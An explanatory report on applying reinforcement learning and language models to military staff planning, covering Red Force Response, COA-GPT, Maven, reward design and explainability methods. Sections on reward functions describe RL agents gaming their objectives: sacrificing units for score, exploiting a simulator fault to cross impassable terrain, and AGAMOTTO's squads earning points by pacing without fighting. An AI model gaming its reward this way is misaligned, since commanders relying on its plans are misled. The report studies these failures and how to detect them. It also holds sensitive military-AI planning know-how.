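Another difficulty is the lack of data. A game serves as its own simulator and can supply as many examples as an agent needs. For locating isolated personnel, RAND found no simulator and only dozens of past cases. Army staffs do not write their plans in a standard form or routinely record them, so there is no large collection of good plans to learn from. Goals can also be hard to state. StarCraft II has a winner and a running score, but staffs have no similar measure of how well they studied the enemy and terrain, and an RL agent cannot train without a score.

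The ratings are rough. According to the technical volume of *Exploring the Feasibility and Utility of Machine Learning-Assisted Command and Control* (Walsh, Menthe and colleagues, 2021), a single officer with experience of the work rated each command process, so nobody knows how far other officers would agree. A difference of one point between two processes means little, but the overall contrast is too wide to depend on one officer's judgement.

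RAND also scored ten AI systems on their capabilities. Deep Q-learning, the method behind Black and Darken's manager, and AlphaZero, the RL program that mastered chess and Go, both received zero for robustness, explainability, learning from little data, and assuredness, which is an expert's ability to confirm that a system works as intended. RAND asked a panel of AI researchers which qualities mattered most, and they rated robustness as extremely important for nine of the ten difficulties and assuredness for seven. Systems that do not learn, such as mathematical planners, were generally easier to check and explain but handled large problems less efficiently. RAND recommended combining methods and suggested using AI only for suitable parts of a larger process.

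### The uses being tried

Several projects follow that advice by each taking on one part of a staff's work. They differ widely in maturity and in how much they use RL.

| Project | Purpose | Status | Role of RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red Force Response, UK | Finding dangerous enemy plans | Demonstrated in two simulated scenarios | Trains the agent that commands the red force |
| Learned manager, US | Better opponents for wargames | Demonstrated in a simple simulation | Chooses where scripted units go |
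| COA-GPT, US Army | Proposing COAs | In field experiments, July 2026 | No battle policy; uses a language model |
| South Korean planning architecture | Automating the planning process | Proposed on paper | One of several suggested methods |
| DASH tools, US Air Force | Air battle management | Tested in experiments in 2025 | None known; language models among the tools |
| Thunderforge, US | Planning at major commands | In use at two commands | None known beyond the training of language models |
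| Maven Smart System, US | Combining and analysing data | In use by more than 100,000 people | None known beyond the training of language models |

Red Force Response is the clearest attempt to bring a learned battle policy into staff planning. Chance, Pender and colleagues at the consultancy Frazer-Nash built it for a project of Dstl, the British defence laboratory, and presented it to NATO's Science and Technology Organization in *Using AI in Wargaming Simulation as a Multi-Domain Decision Support Tool*. Blue planners enter their plan, and an agent learns to defeat it, much as an intelligence officer plays the enemy in a staff war game. The planners can then look for weaknesses before the real enemy does.

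In the main test, blue armour advanced on two bridges under the protection of air defences. The red agent commanded strike aircraft, fighters, jamming aircraft and other units, and had to destroy the armour before it captured the bridges. After training, the agent won 91 per cent of its campaigns, compared with 27 per cent for a plan written by a human user. Replays showed its aircraft waiting at the edge of the air defences' range so they could attack together. Its fighters also protected a satellite ground station, which kept supplying the red side with a picture of the whole battlefield.

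A plan that loses almost three times in four is a weak baseline, and Chance and colleagues do not report a contest with an experienced red team. They acknowledge that a real commander might refuse the risks their agent took. Because the agent looks for the response that earns the most points against blue, it is better suited to finding a dangerous enemy plan than to predicting the likely one, which depends on what the enemy wants and fears.

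Training and testing took about 16 hours on one rented cloud machine. That would fit into the two days a division's planning cell needs for a full plan, but the agent might need retraining whenever blue changed its plan. More realistic simulations also take longer. The air battle ran at 735 steps a second in a simple simulator. The second scenario, a coastal defence, ran at only 85 steps a second in the more detailed commercial simulator Command: Modern Operations. The agent still won 85 per cent of those battles, but training and testing took about 35 hours. Chance and colleagues list larger scenarios and more general agents as future work.

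South Korea's published work is at an earlier stage. Park, Shim and Kim, who include researchers from the defence ministry and the state Agency for Defense Development, propose a system to support planning from the first study of the terrain and enemy to the choice of a COA. It would combine rules, RL and other forms of machine learning, and language models to interpret orders, but they do not report a working system. RAND noted in 2021 that China and Russia had extensive military AI programmes, but a programme's size is little evidence of whether its learned agents can command a battle.

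### Language models that propose plans

The Army Research Laboratory, which trained the TigerClaw agents, has since taken a different kind of planner, COA-GPT, into the field. This language-model system outscored those agents in the 2024 study by Goecks and Waytowich. A user gives it the mission, the terrain and a list of forces, and it returns courses of action with an order for every friendly unit. The user can then ask for changes in ordinary language.

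Goecks and Waytowich generated five plans with each version of the system and simulated each plan ten times. After two rounds of human feedback, the best version scored 3.4 per cent below the human expert. The feedback was the same each time and contained specific tactical advice, such as sending both friendly aviation units against the enemy's aviation, so part of the improvement came from the people who wrote the feedback. The model also received the position of every enemy unit, which a real headquarters would rarely know.

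COA-GPT's main advantage over the RL agents was that it produced a plan within seconds, with no training battles. If the forces or terrain changed, a user could describe the new situation instead of retraining the system, although the researchers tested this only on TigerClaw. COA-GPT's losses were heavier, possibly because, unlike the RL agents, it could not adjust its orders during the battle.

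Both sides of this comparison are now dated. The language model came out in 2023, and the RL agents, from 2022, used A3C instead of the stronger PPO. Language models have improved greatly since then. The result is good evidence that a general model could match a specialised agent in one small battle in 2024. A comparison between current systems could show a different gap, or even favour the other side.

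In July 2026 the Army tried COA-GPT at Fort Irwin, California, during Project Convergence Capstone 6, its largest experimental exercise. The U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026) describes a testbed in which leaders can convey their intent by drawing on a shared map. The Army says the system, which remains experimental, could cut planning from days or hours to seconds, but its account gives no figures for the quality of the plans or how often soldiers had to correct them.

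### Air battles and wargames

Air battle management means directing aircraft, sensors and weapons as an air battle develops. It is a broader task than flying one aircraft, which RL agents have already done in flight tests. The US Air Force tested commercial tools for air battle management in a series of experiments called DASH. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that the best of several AI tools produced tactical courses of action faster and with fewer errors than military professionals.

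The scenario involved several services and went beyond normal Air Force training, so the professionals were working on an unfamiliar problem. Picking out the best of several tools also makes AI as a whole look better than it is, because a headquarters would have to know in advance which one to buy. *Air Force AI shortens targeting attack from 10 minutes to 10 seconds* (Osborn, 2026) quotes a speaker who mentions language models and "agentic workflows" in connection with the third experiment. In the defence industry, "agentic" usually describes a language model that carries out a series of steps with other software, and such a system need not have learned anything from simulated battles.

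Mistakes matter less in wargaming, because a poor move by a simulated enemy makes the exercise less realistic but hurts nobody. Black and Darken want to use learned agents to make opponents less predictable than scripted ones. Army staff colleges are already trying AI opponents of some kind. *US Army Command and General Staff College leads AI integration* (Hauck, 2026) describes student officers meeting in November 2025 to check the enemy reactions that an AI tool had generated during an exercise.

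### What headquarters use in 2026

The most widely used system is Maven Smart System, made by the US software company Palantir. It combines information from many sources so that staff can analyse it and manage operations. In May 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) reported plans for thousands of users at five of the US military's combatant commands, the headquarters that run operations in a region or field. By September 2026, more than 100,000 personnel were using it (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The Pentagon's AI chief said it had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). In October, the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*).

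*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes another Palantir data-fusion product, MetaConstellation. Computer-vision models find vehicles and buildings in images, language-processing software searches text for useful intelligence, and rules set by the user trigger alerts. Staff can also ask questions in plain English. None of this requires a policy for fighting a battle. Wood and colleagues argue that criticisms of one type of military AI often do not apply to another. Evidence in favour of one type often does not apply to another either, so Maven having 100,000 users is not evidence that an RL agent can plan an attack.

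Language models are bringing such software closer to command decisions. Park, Shim and Kim cite reports that the US military had integrated Claude, Anthropic's language model, into Maven, where it helped analyse intelligence and prioritise possible targets. Tucker (2026), in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, reports on a tool meant to go further and on concerns about how much power such software should have. The Army is also developing Next Generation Command and Control, a new set of command software, with industry teams that support two infantry divisions. The U.S. Army's *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control* describes a request for companies' ideas, so some of the software's AI functions may still be a long way from use.

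The US commands for the Pacific and Europe already use Thunderforge, a programme of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, for planning and simulation. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a Breaking Defense item, says Thunderforge's AI agents can build a simulation scenario in hours instead of weeks. It also says that in a test by an unnamed defence research organisation, planning teams completed mission analysis 36 per cent faster, and their work was at least as good as a control group's.

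Mission analysis is only the first part of planning, before a staff develops and compares COAs. Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, promotional material for an e-book, applies the same figure to all strategic and operational planning time. If mission analysis took a third of a staff's time and nothing else changed, finishing it 36 per cent sooner would shorten the whole process by only 12 per cent. Results elsewhere have been mixed, and Mitchell (2026), in *Where AI is — and isn’t — accelerating military missions today*, reports that some early results in the US services have fallen short of the hype.

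These systems use RL indirectly, because developers use it to train language models. A model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a large collection of writing. Developers then usually train it further with RL. In one common method, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which they will prefer, and the language model learns to produce answers with higher predicted ratings. In another, the model receives rewards for solving problems that a program can check, such as mathematics or coding tasks. In RL terms, the text so far is the state, the next piece of text is the action, and the language model is the policy.

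This approach differs from TigerClaw in how the model is rewarded. A TigerClaw agent learned its tactics from the points it scored in simulated battles. A general language model is rewarded for answers that people prefer or a program can verify, and its knowledge of tactics comes mainly from text. It can write reasons for a plan in fluent staff language, but those reasons may not explain why it chose the plan. A developer could combine the two approaches by training a language model on the results of simulated battles, but would then need a simulator and a scoring rule, as the TigerClaw developers did.

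## Reward functions and the behaviour they produce

A commander's intent tells subordinates what an operation is for, so that they can act sensibly when the plan fails. An RL agent has only its score, so anything the designers left out of the reward function has no influence on what it learns. The TigerClaw task force was supposed to open the way for the division's main attack, but the StarCraft II agent earned points for crossing a riverbed and destroying units. Training can therefore succeed, in that the score climbs and levels off, and still produce an agent that fights in a way no officer would have ordered.

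### The price of a lost unit

Goecks and colleagues at the Army Research Laboratory found that their agents would sacrifice units if this led to a higher score at the end of the battle. The researchers already deducted points for losses, but found the deduction hard to balance against the other goals.

Suppose a unit earns 10 points for crossing the wadi, as in TigerClaw, and then has a probability p of being destroyed, which deducts L points. Ignoring any points for destroying enemy units, the expected score for crossing is 10 − Lp, while a force that stays on its own bank scores zero. If L is 10, crossing is better than staying unless destruction is certain. If L is 30, crossing is better only when the risk is below one in three, and if L is 100, only when it is below one in ten. If every crossing is riskier than the threshold for the chosen L, the best policy is not to attack.

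Park and colleagues, in their work with OpSim, warn of the opposite failure, in which an agent rewarded for destroying the enemy and penalised for losses can learn to avoid combat. A commander would accept heavy losses to hold a bridge that the whole division needs, but very few for a diversion. The agent, however, has a single value of L, which somebody chose before training.

Minor entries in the scoring rule can also produce behaviour that looks like tactics. In the later OpSim experiments, units with no assigned goal location lost points whenever they moved. If this penalty kept a company at the rear, a staff officer might mistake it for a reserve.

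### Exploiting the simulator

In early experiments, Goecks and colleagues found that a fault in the simulator let an agent drive armour across terrain that was supposed to be impassable. That would be a large advantage in an attack that has to use a few crossing points, and the scoring rule did not distinguish it from good tactics.

AI researchers use the term "reward hacking" when an agent earns reward in a way that defeats its designers' purpose. It is hard to notice from the training results because the score goes up. Goecks and colleagues write that people often discover such exploits only by carefully examining what the trained agent does, and they regard tools for replaying and visualising its battles as essential.

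Park and colleagues at the laboratory later reported that, over hundreds of thousands of simulated battles, their agent found and exploited weaknesses in the wargame engine, and that this helped to strengthen the engine. They suggest using RL to test other defence systems during development.

Tanks crossing an impassable riverbed are easy to recognise as an error. But if the simulator made helicopters slightly too hard to shoot down, an agent would learn to lead with helicopters, and a replay would look like a sensible use of air power. Finding that fault would require checking the simulator's figures against outside evidence.

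### How the discount factor changes tactics

The discount factor γ can change the tactics an agent learns, even if the simulator is perfect and the rewards stay the same. Boron and Darken, for example, used it to steer their agents towards principles of war such as mass.

An invented example shows how this can happen. It uses a Lanchester model, as Boron and Darken did, in which each side's losses depend on the other's strength. Under Lanchester's square law, a side of strength A that defeats a side of strength D has a strength of √(A² − D²) left. Three companies, each of strength 1, attack a defender of strength 2. If they attack together, they win with a combined strength of about 2.2 left. If they attack one at a time, the defender destroys all three and has a strength of 1 left.

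If the score counts only the enemy strength destroyed, the massed attack earns 2 points and the piecemeal attack 1. If the companies need ten moves to assemble, the massed attack is worth 2 × γ¹⁰ at the start, where γ is the discount factor. With γ at 0.99, this is 1.81 points, so the agent waits and concentrates its force. With γ at 0.90, it is 0.70, so the agent sends each company in as it arrives. An officer might read the second plan as a misjudgement of the enemy's strength, although a training setting caused it.

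### AGAMOTTO

AGAMOTTO, the West Point prototype for squads and platoons, shows what can happen when the reward function looks reasonable. Corbett wanted to let a leader enter the terrain, the enemy and the mission, then have an agent train on that battle and propose a plan. The plan had to be ready within six hours. He used a desktop costing $4,000 to $5,000 because a small unit may not be able to reach a data centre.

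The test battle set one squad of about ten soldiers against another in Razish, a mock village at Fort Irwin. Blue's task was to "attack to destroy", which means making the enemy unit unable to fight. The agent received only six numbers, its own coordinates and those of its objective, so it had no information about how many soldiers were left, whether they were under fire or where the walls were. The simulator ran at 50 times normal speed and did not let soldiers enter buildings or take cover in them.

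Corbett's reward function was as follows:

| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| Enemy squad destroyed (ends the battle) | +5 |
| Friendly squad destroyed (ends the battle) | −5 |
| One enemy soldier killed | +0.45 |
| One friendly soldier killed | −0.50 |
| A decision that brings the squad closer to the enemy | +0.002 |
| A decision that takes it farther away | −0.0008 |
| Collision with an obstacle | −0.002 |
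| 5,000 steps reached (ends the battle) | 0 |

The reward for moving closer to the enemy guides the agent. Without it, a squad that begins by moving randomly in a large area might never meet the enemy, and would then have nothing to learn from.

Corbett ran the training five times. The baseline included a "curiosity" bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations, and each of the other runs changed one thing.

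| Training run | Average reward | Minutes | Enemy killed per battle | Friendly losses per battle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 7.75 | 229 | 0 | 0 |
| No curiosity bonus | 8.20 | 155 | 0 | 0 |
| Smaller learning steps | 1.77 | 209 | 0 | 1 |
| Shorter stretches of experience | 8.66 | 212 | 0 | 0 |
| No points for individual soldiers | 2.04 | 211 | 1 | 0.5 |

All five runs finished well within the six-hour limit, but none learned to carry out the mission. In the three with the highest scores, nobody on either side died, so someone choosing a policy by its score would have picked one that did not fight. The only run in which any enemy died came fourth. It used a different reward function, so its score is not directly comparable, but if the figures count soldiers, restoring the missing points would raise the score only to about 2.24.

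### What the reward table encourages

With no enemy killed, the squad can gain points only from the table's 0.002-point reward for moving closer. To reach 7.75, the baseline squad must have earned this reward at least 3,875 times in an average battle. Over the full 5,000 steps, the reward can total up to 10 points. A perfect victory, with ten enemy soldiers killed and no losses, earns 9.5 points plus whatever the squad earned for moving closer.

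The squad can earn these points without making real progress. One step forward and one step back earn 0.002 − 0.0008 = 0.0012 points, so pacing back and forth for a whole battle earns 3 points. Circling the enemy in a slowly tightening spiral would earn nearly the full 10, because any reduction in distance earns the same reward, however small.

Fighting is much less rewarding for an agent that has not yet learned to fight well. If it wins half its battles, the +5 and −5 cancel out, but it loses 0.05 points each time soldiers are exchanged one for one, while staying out of range carries no penalty.

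Discounting further reduces the value of a distant victory. With Corbett's γ of 0.99, an endless series of 0.002-point rewards is always worth 0.2 points. A guaranteed 5 points for destroying the enemy squad is worth the same 0.2 when it is 320 decisions away, and about 0.0002 when it is 1,000 away. At the start of a long approach, the final reward hardly affects what the agent learns.

This explanation is an inference from the table and the averages. Corbett does not report the paths the squads took, so they may simply have walked towards the enemy and run out of time. His own explanation is that the agents settled too early on a locally optimal policy, one that small changes would not improve, and missed better plans that a leader might have found. The two explanations are compatible. A squad that approached and then won would have scored more than one that only approached, so a better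 policy existed, and the reward table helps to explain why training could stop short of it. The agent's very limited view of the battle may also have contributed, and some of the differences could be luck, because each setting was run only once.

Corbett's text mentions small penalties at every step to encourage speed, but the table does not list any. A large enough penalty would cancel the reward for pacing, but if the rest of the table is complete, the results rule out a penalty that large. The run without curiosity averaged 8.20 points with no kills, and even a squad that moved closer on all 5,000 steps could earn only 10, so the penalty was at most 0.00036 points a step. Two steps of pacing would still have earned at least 0.00048 points.

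The first OpSim experiment has a similar gap. The agent destroyed 8.4 red units per battle on average, at 1 point each, yet Goecks and colleagues report a mean blue reward of 195. Perhaps the program counted individual vehicles, or repeatedly awarded points for damage. Anyone trying to explain why the agent fought as it did would need to know which.

### When intermediate rewards are safe

Reward shaping means adding rewards to guide an agent towards its goal, and its dangers have long been known. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out when such rewards leave the best policy unchanged. Klassen (2016), in slides about the paper that share its title, describes how Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. It rode in circles around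 its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

The solution is to give every situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and to reward the agent only for changes in potential. The extra reward F for going from s to s′ has to take this form:

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

It works because almost everything cancels. When the agent leaves a situation, it gives back the potential it gained by arriving there. As *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) shows, a battle of T steps that would have earned a return of G earns this instead:

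G′ = G + γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

When the extra rewards are added up over a battle, only the potentials of the first and last situations remain. The agent's policy has no effect on where the battle starts. The last term shrinks to nothing in a very long battle, and designers can remove it from shorter ones by setting the potential of every final situation to zero. The extra rewards then change the return of every policy by the same amount, so the best policy stays the same.

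Without discounting (γ = 1), a quick check is whether the extra rewards around every closed loop add up to zero (Brown University, 2024). TigerClaw's points for crossing the wadi pass for a unit that crosses and returns, because it gains 10 and then loses 10. AGAMOTTO's approach rewards fail because a step forward and a step back give a net gain of 0.0012. Making the reward and the penalty equal in size would remove the gain from simple pacing, but an agent could still gain by taking nine oblique steps that each bring it slightly closer and then one step straight back.

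No potential can produce Corbett's table with the γ of 0.99 that AGAMOTTO used. The table gives no points for standing still, while the formula gives (0.99 − 1) × Φ(s), which is zero only if Φ(s) is zero. To match the table, Φ(s) would have to be zero everywhere, but then the formula would also give nothing for moving closer, which the table rewards.

A version that meets the condition would base the potential on distance, for example Φ = −0.002 for every metre between the squad and the enemy:

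| First two moves, starting 500 metres away | First reward | Second reward | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand still twice | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | 0.0199 |
| One metre forward, one metre back | 0.0120 | 0.0080 | 0.0199 |

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the positive reward for the step back is normal with discounting, although it looks like the same mistake. Single steps in a loop can earn points, but the discounted total depends only on where the agent starts and ends, so looping gives it no advantage over standing still.

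Ng and colleagues showed that any addition to the reward function that fails the condition may make a worse policy optimal, unless the designers know more about the problem. Some of these additions are harmless in a particular battle, but somebody has to establish that case by case.

Shaping that meets the condition preserves the best policy but does not guarantee that training will find it, and a badly chosen potential can slow learning. Klassen points out that the ideal potential would be the highest return achievable from each situation, which is what the agent is trying to learn. The basic reward function also still determines which policy is best, so if it makes sacrificing a platoon worthwhile, even perfectly designed shaping will not change that.

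### Putting priorities and doctrine into the reward

One response is to let the commander's priorities change the reward. Möbius, Kallfass and colleagues (2023), from Airbus and the German armed forces, tried this in a battalion-level simulation with up to ten companies on each side. In *Incorporation of Military Doctrines and Objectives into an AI Agent*, they gave each priority its own reward function. The operator selects a priority, such as attacking as quickly as possible or keeping losses low, and the agent receives it as text along with its information about the battle. Late in training, the program drew priorities at random, so a single policy learned to follow all of them.

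In the example Möbius and colleagues published, the same policy moves a battalion differently under the two priorities. An agent trained with three priorities learned more slowly at first than an agent trained with one, but later overtook it. The researchers attribute its later lead to the wider range of tactics it tried because its goals varied. Their server could complete a training run of a billion simulation steps within seven days.

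This partly solves the problem of the fixed penalty for losses, because an operator can change the balance between speed and casualties after training, even in the middle of a battle. But people still have to write a reward function for every priority, and any of these functions could contain a mistake like AGAMOTTO's. Möbius and colleagues do not measure how reliably the agent keeps to the priority it receives. Its orders also come from a vocabulary of only 22 words and symbols, and hand-written scripts carry them out.

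They added some extra rewards to help early in training, including one for producing meaningful sentences. Such rewards can distort the final policy unless they meet the condition of Ng and colleagues or disappear in time. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes a method by Behboudian and colleagues that reduces the influence of the extra rewards to zero by the end of training.

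Doctrine is harder to turn into points than a preference for speed is. Basak, Zaroukian and colleagues (2021) at the Army Research Laboratory describe doctrine as a guide to action and propose using it to guide groups of agents in tasks too complex for unguided learning. Officers are supposed to apply such guidance with judgement, whereas a reward function has to assign a number to each departure from it. For fixed boundaries such as no-go areas, Möbius and colleagues considered it necessary to change the simulation itself. Unlike a hard limit, a penalty discourages agents from entering a closed area but does not prevent it.

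### Learning from the leader's own plan

Corbett concludes that pure RL of the kind he tested is unlikely to be used at the tactical level. He proposes starting from a plan, which every leader already has, because even a mediocre one should be better than random movement. He discusses two methods but had tested neither.

Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning (GAIL) trains a second network, the discriminator, to tell the leader's actions from the agent's. Its output D(s, a) is close to 1 when an action looks like the leader's. The agent then trains on the reward −log(1 − D), so an action rated 0.9 earns 2.30 points and one rated 0.5 earns 0.69. This reward doesn't include the points for kills and distance, so the agent no longer has an incentive to pace back and forth, but it also has no incentive to improve on the plan.

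Advantage-weighted actor-critic (AWAC) combines the plan with the mission rewards. A critic estimates each action's advantage A, which is how much more reward it should bring than the policy's average in that situation. The agent copies actions from its stored experience, including the leader's plan, with a weight of exp(A/λ), where λ sets how selective the agent is. With λ at 1, an action with an advantage of 2 gets a weight of 7.4, and one with an advantage of −2 gets 0.14. This lets the agent keep the good parts of a plan and drop the bad ones.

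In TigerClaw, one human demonstration sharply reduced an agent's losses, which is some evidence for this approach. But that demonstration recorded a complete and successful battle. A squad leader's plan is a route and an intention that nobody has yet carried out, and it may give an agent little help once the enemy forces the squad off the route. Park and colleagues started from random behaviour in OpSim because imitation, although faster, can keep an agent from finding tactics that people would not have considered.

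AWAC would also leave the reward table unchanged. Starting from the leader's plan might bring the squad into contact with the enemy often enough for the agent to learn that winning earns more than approaching. But the critic would still calculate its advantages from the same points, including the 0.0012 for a step forward and a step back.

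## Why a learned policy is hard to explain, and the methods that try

A reader can work out from AGAMOTTO's reward table that pacing back and forth earns points, but not why a squad turned left at a particular wall, because the trained policy picks each move. Shukla, Dozier and Henslee (2024), in *Learning behavior of offline reinforcement learning agents*, call the inability of RL agents to explain their decisions a major barrier to adoption, especially in defence. Researchers have developed several methods for explaining a policy's decisions. Each suits a particular question, and some can produce a convincing but false explanation.

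### What makes a policy opaque

A neural network stores its policy as numerical weights and doesn't record reasons for its decisions. *AI-Based Military Decision Support Using Natural Language* (Möbius, Kallfass et al., 2022) describes an early version of the battalion-level agent from Airbus and the German Army. The part that turns the agent's decisions into words has about 340,000 weights, and the memory layer at its core must have at least two million more. No single weight stands for "keep a reserve", so a full list of the weights would describe the policy completely and accurately but wouldn't help anyone understand it.

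The reason for an action may also be something that happens much later. In the German simulation, artillery or helicopters can take up to 15 minutes to affect the battle after the agent requests them. An order to halt a company may look timid to someone who does not know that helicopters are on the way. An officer could explain that the company is waiting for them, but the agent has only learned that halting in similar situations led to higher returns.

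Units also act together, so a move can look like a blunder when judged alone, as when scouts draw fire while tanks cross a river. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* argues that most explanation methods are built for a single agent and handle cooperation and competition poorly. Researchers can measure a unit's importance by replacing its orders with random ones and seeing how far the score falls, but they may have to do this for combinations of units as well. TigerClaw's five groups have 31 possible combinations, and 16 separate units would have 65,535.

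Finally, the policy reflects the simulator. "We would lose too many tanks at the bridge" may correctly explain why the agent avoided the bridge, but be wrong about how many tanks would be lost in a real battle. In TigerClaw, explaining the agent's tactics would partly mean explaining the researchers' damage estimates.

### Matching methods to a commander's questions

A commander who receives a plan from an agent might ask several questions about it, and no method answers them all.

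| Question | Method | What the commander receives |
|---|---|---|
| Why this plan? | Input saliency | The parts of the situation that most affected the choice |
| Why not that one? | Splitting the predicted reward | The expected gains and costs of each option |
| What would change the choice? | Counterfactual comparison | A similar situation in which the agent gives a different order |
| What is expected to happen? | Summaries of key moments | Selected scenes from simulated battles |
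| When would it fail? | Criticality and safety margins | The moments when a mistake would cost most |
| What does it do in general? | Copying the policy | A table, tree or set of rules that imitates the agent |

*xSRL* (2024) asked participants in its user studies similar questions about what an agent would do, why it chose an action and whether it would reach its goal safely.

An invented example can show how each method works. An agent commands a tank company that has to cross a river. The company can cross by a bridge or a ford, or hold on the near bank. An enemy anti-tank team covers the bridge, the bed of the ford is firm, and the company has 80 per cent of its fuel. The agent estimates a return of 6 points for the ford, 4 for the bridge and 1 for holding, so it chooses the ford.

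### Input saliency

A saliency map highlights the parts of the input that most affect the agent's output. One way to make such a map is to change the input and watch the result:

1. Record the agent's estimates for the real situation.
2. Change one item and leave everything else alone.
3. Run the network again and note how far the estimates move.
4. Repeat for the other items, and give the brightest colours to those that caused the largest changes.

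| Change to the situation | Ford | Bridge | Ford's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Anti-tank team removed | 6.0 | 8.0 | −2.0 |
| Bed of the ford soft | 3.0 | 4.0 | −1.0 |
| Fuel at 60 per cent | 5.8 | 3.9 | 1.9 |

The ford's lead changes by 4 points for the anti-tank team, 3 for the river bed and 0.1 for the fuel gauge. On the map, the team would be brightest and the gauge almost dark.

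Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, used this approach in a simple strategy game. They removed a tank from the agent's input, turned friends into enemies, swapped large objects for small ones or forts for cities, and changed an object's health by 30 per cent. Because they changed whole objects instead of single points in an image, people could relate the result to the game.

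A bright spot on the anti-tank team does not show whether the team attracts the agent or repels it. Changing one item at a time can also hide a cause. If two anti-tank teams covered the bridge and either could stop the company, removing one would change little. Both would appear dark on the map, although together they determined the route.

### Splitting the predicted reward

An agent's estimate of 6 points for the ford does not show where the points come from. Reward decomposition keeps the different kinds of reward apart. The designers label each kind, and the agent learns a separate estimate for each. In the notation of Anderson and colleagues, the total is their sum:

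Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a), for every kind of reward c

Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in situation s. When Q is split into parts, the agent still chooses the action with the highest total, but a person can compare the parts.

| Expected points | Ford | Bridge | Ford minus bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground gained | 7 | 8 | −1 |
| Enemy destroyed | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| Own losses | −2 | −7 | +5 |
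| Total | 6 | 4 | +2 |

This explains why the bridge was not chosen, in terms a staff already uses. Choosing the bridge would gain more ground and destroy more of the enemy, but the extra losses would outweigh both. The figures are in points, however, so −7 does not mean seven tanks.

Such a chart could have exposed the problem with AGAMOTTO. A leader who saw a tall bar for "approach" and almost nothing for "enemy destroyed" would have had reason not to use the plan. *Towards global explainability of artificial intelligence agent tactics in close air combat* applies reward decomposition to simulated dogfights and shows the strengths and weaknesses of an agent's tactics in different engagements.

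The designers must either build the separate estimates into the agent or train them afterwards, and they choose which kinds of reward to separate. If "own losses" counts tanks and scouts together, the chart cannot show that the agent protected its tanks by sacrificing scouts.

### Summaries of key moments

A commander does not have time to watch 200 simulated battles. A summary method picks out the moments when the choice mattered most, often by comparing the best and worst options:

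Importance = highest estimate − lowest estimate

At the river, the difference is 6 − 1 = 5. On the road to it, where every reasonable order earns about the same, the difference might be 0.3. The program ranks all the moments, removes near-duplicates and plays the top few. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) used a similar rule, inspired by the HIGHLIGHTS method, to choose 100 of the 306 situations its agent encountered.

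When a force has several agents, a list of dramatic scenes may leave out how they worked together. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, by Boggess, Kraus and Feng, proposes summaries that show the order of tasks and which agents cooperated. It also proposes a way for users to ask questions, such as when an agent will do something.

The weakness of the importance rule is that it relies on the agent's own estimates. If the agent rates an ambush site as ordinary road, its estimates for the options there will differ little, and the summary will leave the site out. A commander reading the summary would then see the dangers the agent had learned to recognize, but not the ambush site.

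### Counterfactual comparisons

A counterfactual explanation describes a similar situation in which the agent would have acted differently. In the river example, the company would have used the bridge if the anti-tank team had been absent, or if the bed of the ford had been soft. A saliency map shows how strongly each item affects the estimates, whereas a counterfactual identifies a change large enough to alter the order.

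Finding an explanation means searching a very large number of possible situations. Gajcin and colleagues compared four search methods on an agent that moves hire bikes between five stations, in a simulation modelled on New York's scheme. All four found an explanation in 99 per cent of cases, but they differed in speed and realism.

| Method | Preparation | Time per explanation | Realistic situations |
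|---|---|---|---|
| Redraw the situation, using a model trained on past data | More than half a day | Under a thousandth of a second | 82% |
| Search a tree of possible actions | None | 191 seconds | 100% |
| Search for different future actions | None | 35 seconds | 100% |
| Search for different past actions | None | 71 seconds | 100% |

The fast method produced impossible situations almost one time in five, such as a station holding more bikes than it had room for. The equivalent in TigerClaw might be a tank company placed in the middle of the wadi. The slower methods avoided this because they reached every situation through actions in the simulation. Searching the future suits a commander who wants to know what could change the plan, while searching the past suits a review after the battle. A 35-second wait for an answer would be acceptable in a division planning cell but too long for a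 company under fire.

In *Combining AI control systems and human decision support via robustness and criticality*, Woods, Grushin and colleagues (2024) look for the smallest change to the input that would alter the agent's decision. With an ordinary network, this change may be a pattern of noise that means nothing to a person. They therefore train the agent to resist such noise, so that only a meaningful change can alter its choice. In the video game Beamrider, their agent steered right to avoid an obstacle. The obstacle moved to the right in the altered input that made the agent go left, and disappeared in the one that kept it going straight. Both results suggest that the obstacle caused the turn.

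### Finding where a mistake would cost most

Woods and colleagues, who include a researcher from the US Air Force Research Laboratory, also deal with failure. They define criticality as the reward an agent can expect to lose if it makes a certain number of mistakes at a given moment. To measure it, they run the simulation normally, then run it again several times with random actions in place of the agent's next few choices, and compare the average scores. The safety margin is the number of random actions the agent can take before the expected loss passes a limit set by the user.

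At the river, one random choice among the three options would earn (6 + 4 + 1) ÷ 3 = 3.7 points on average, 2.3 less than the best option. If the commander will accept a loss of only 2 points, the safety margin is zero and a person should check the order. On the approach road, several random orders might lose less than half a point in total.

Running all these simulations during a battle would take too long, so the researchers run them beforehand and record how the measured losses relate to a rougher figure that the agent can compute immediately. During use, the program calculates the rough figure and looks up the matching safety margin in a table. In Beamrider, the moments with the lowest 5 per cent of safety margins could account for 47 per cent of the agent's losses, so a person with little time could concentrate on those moments.

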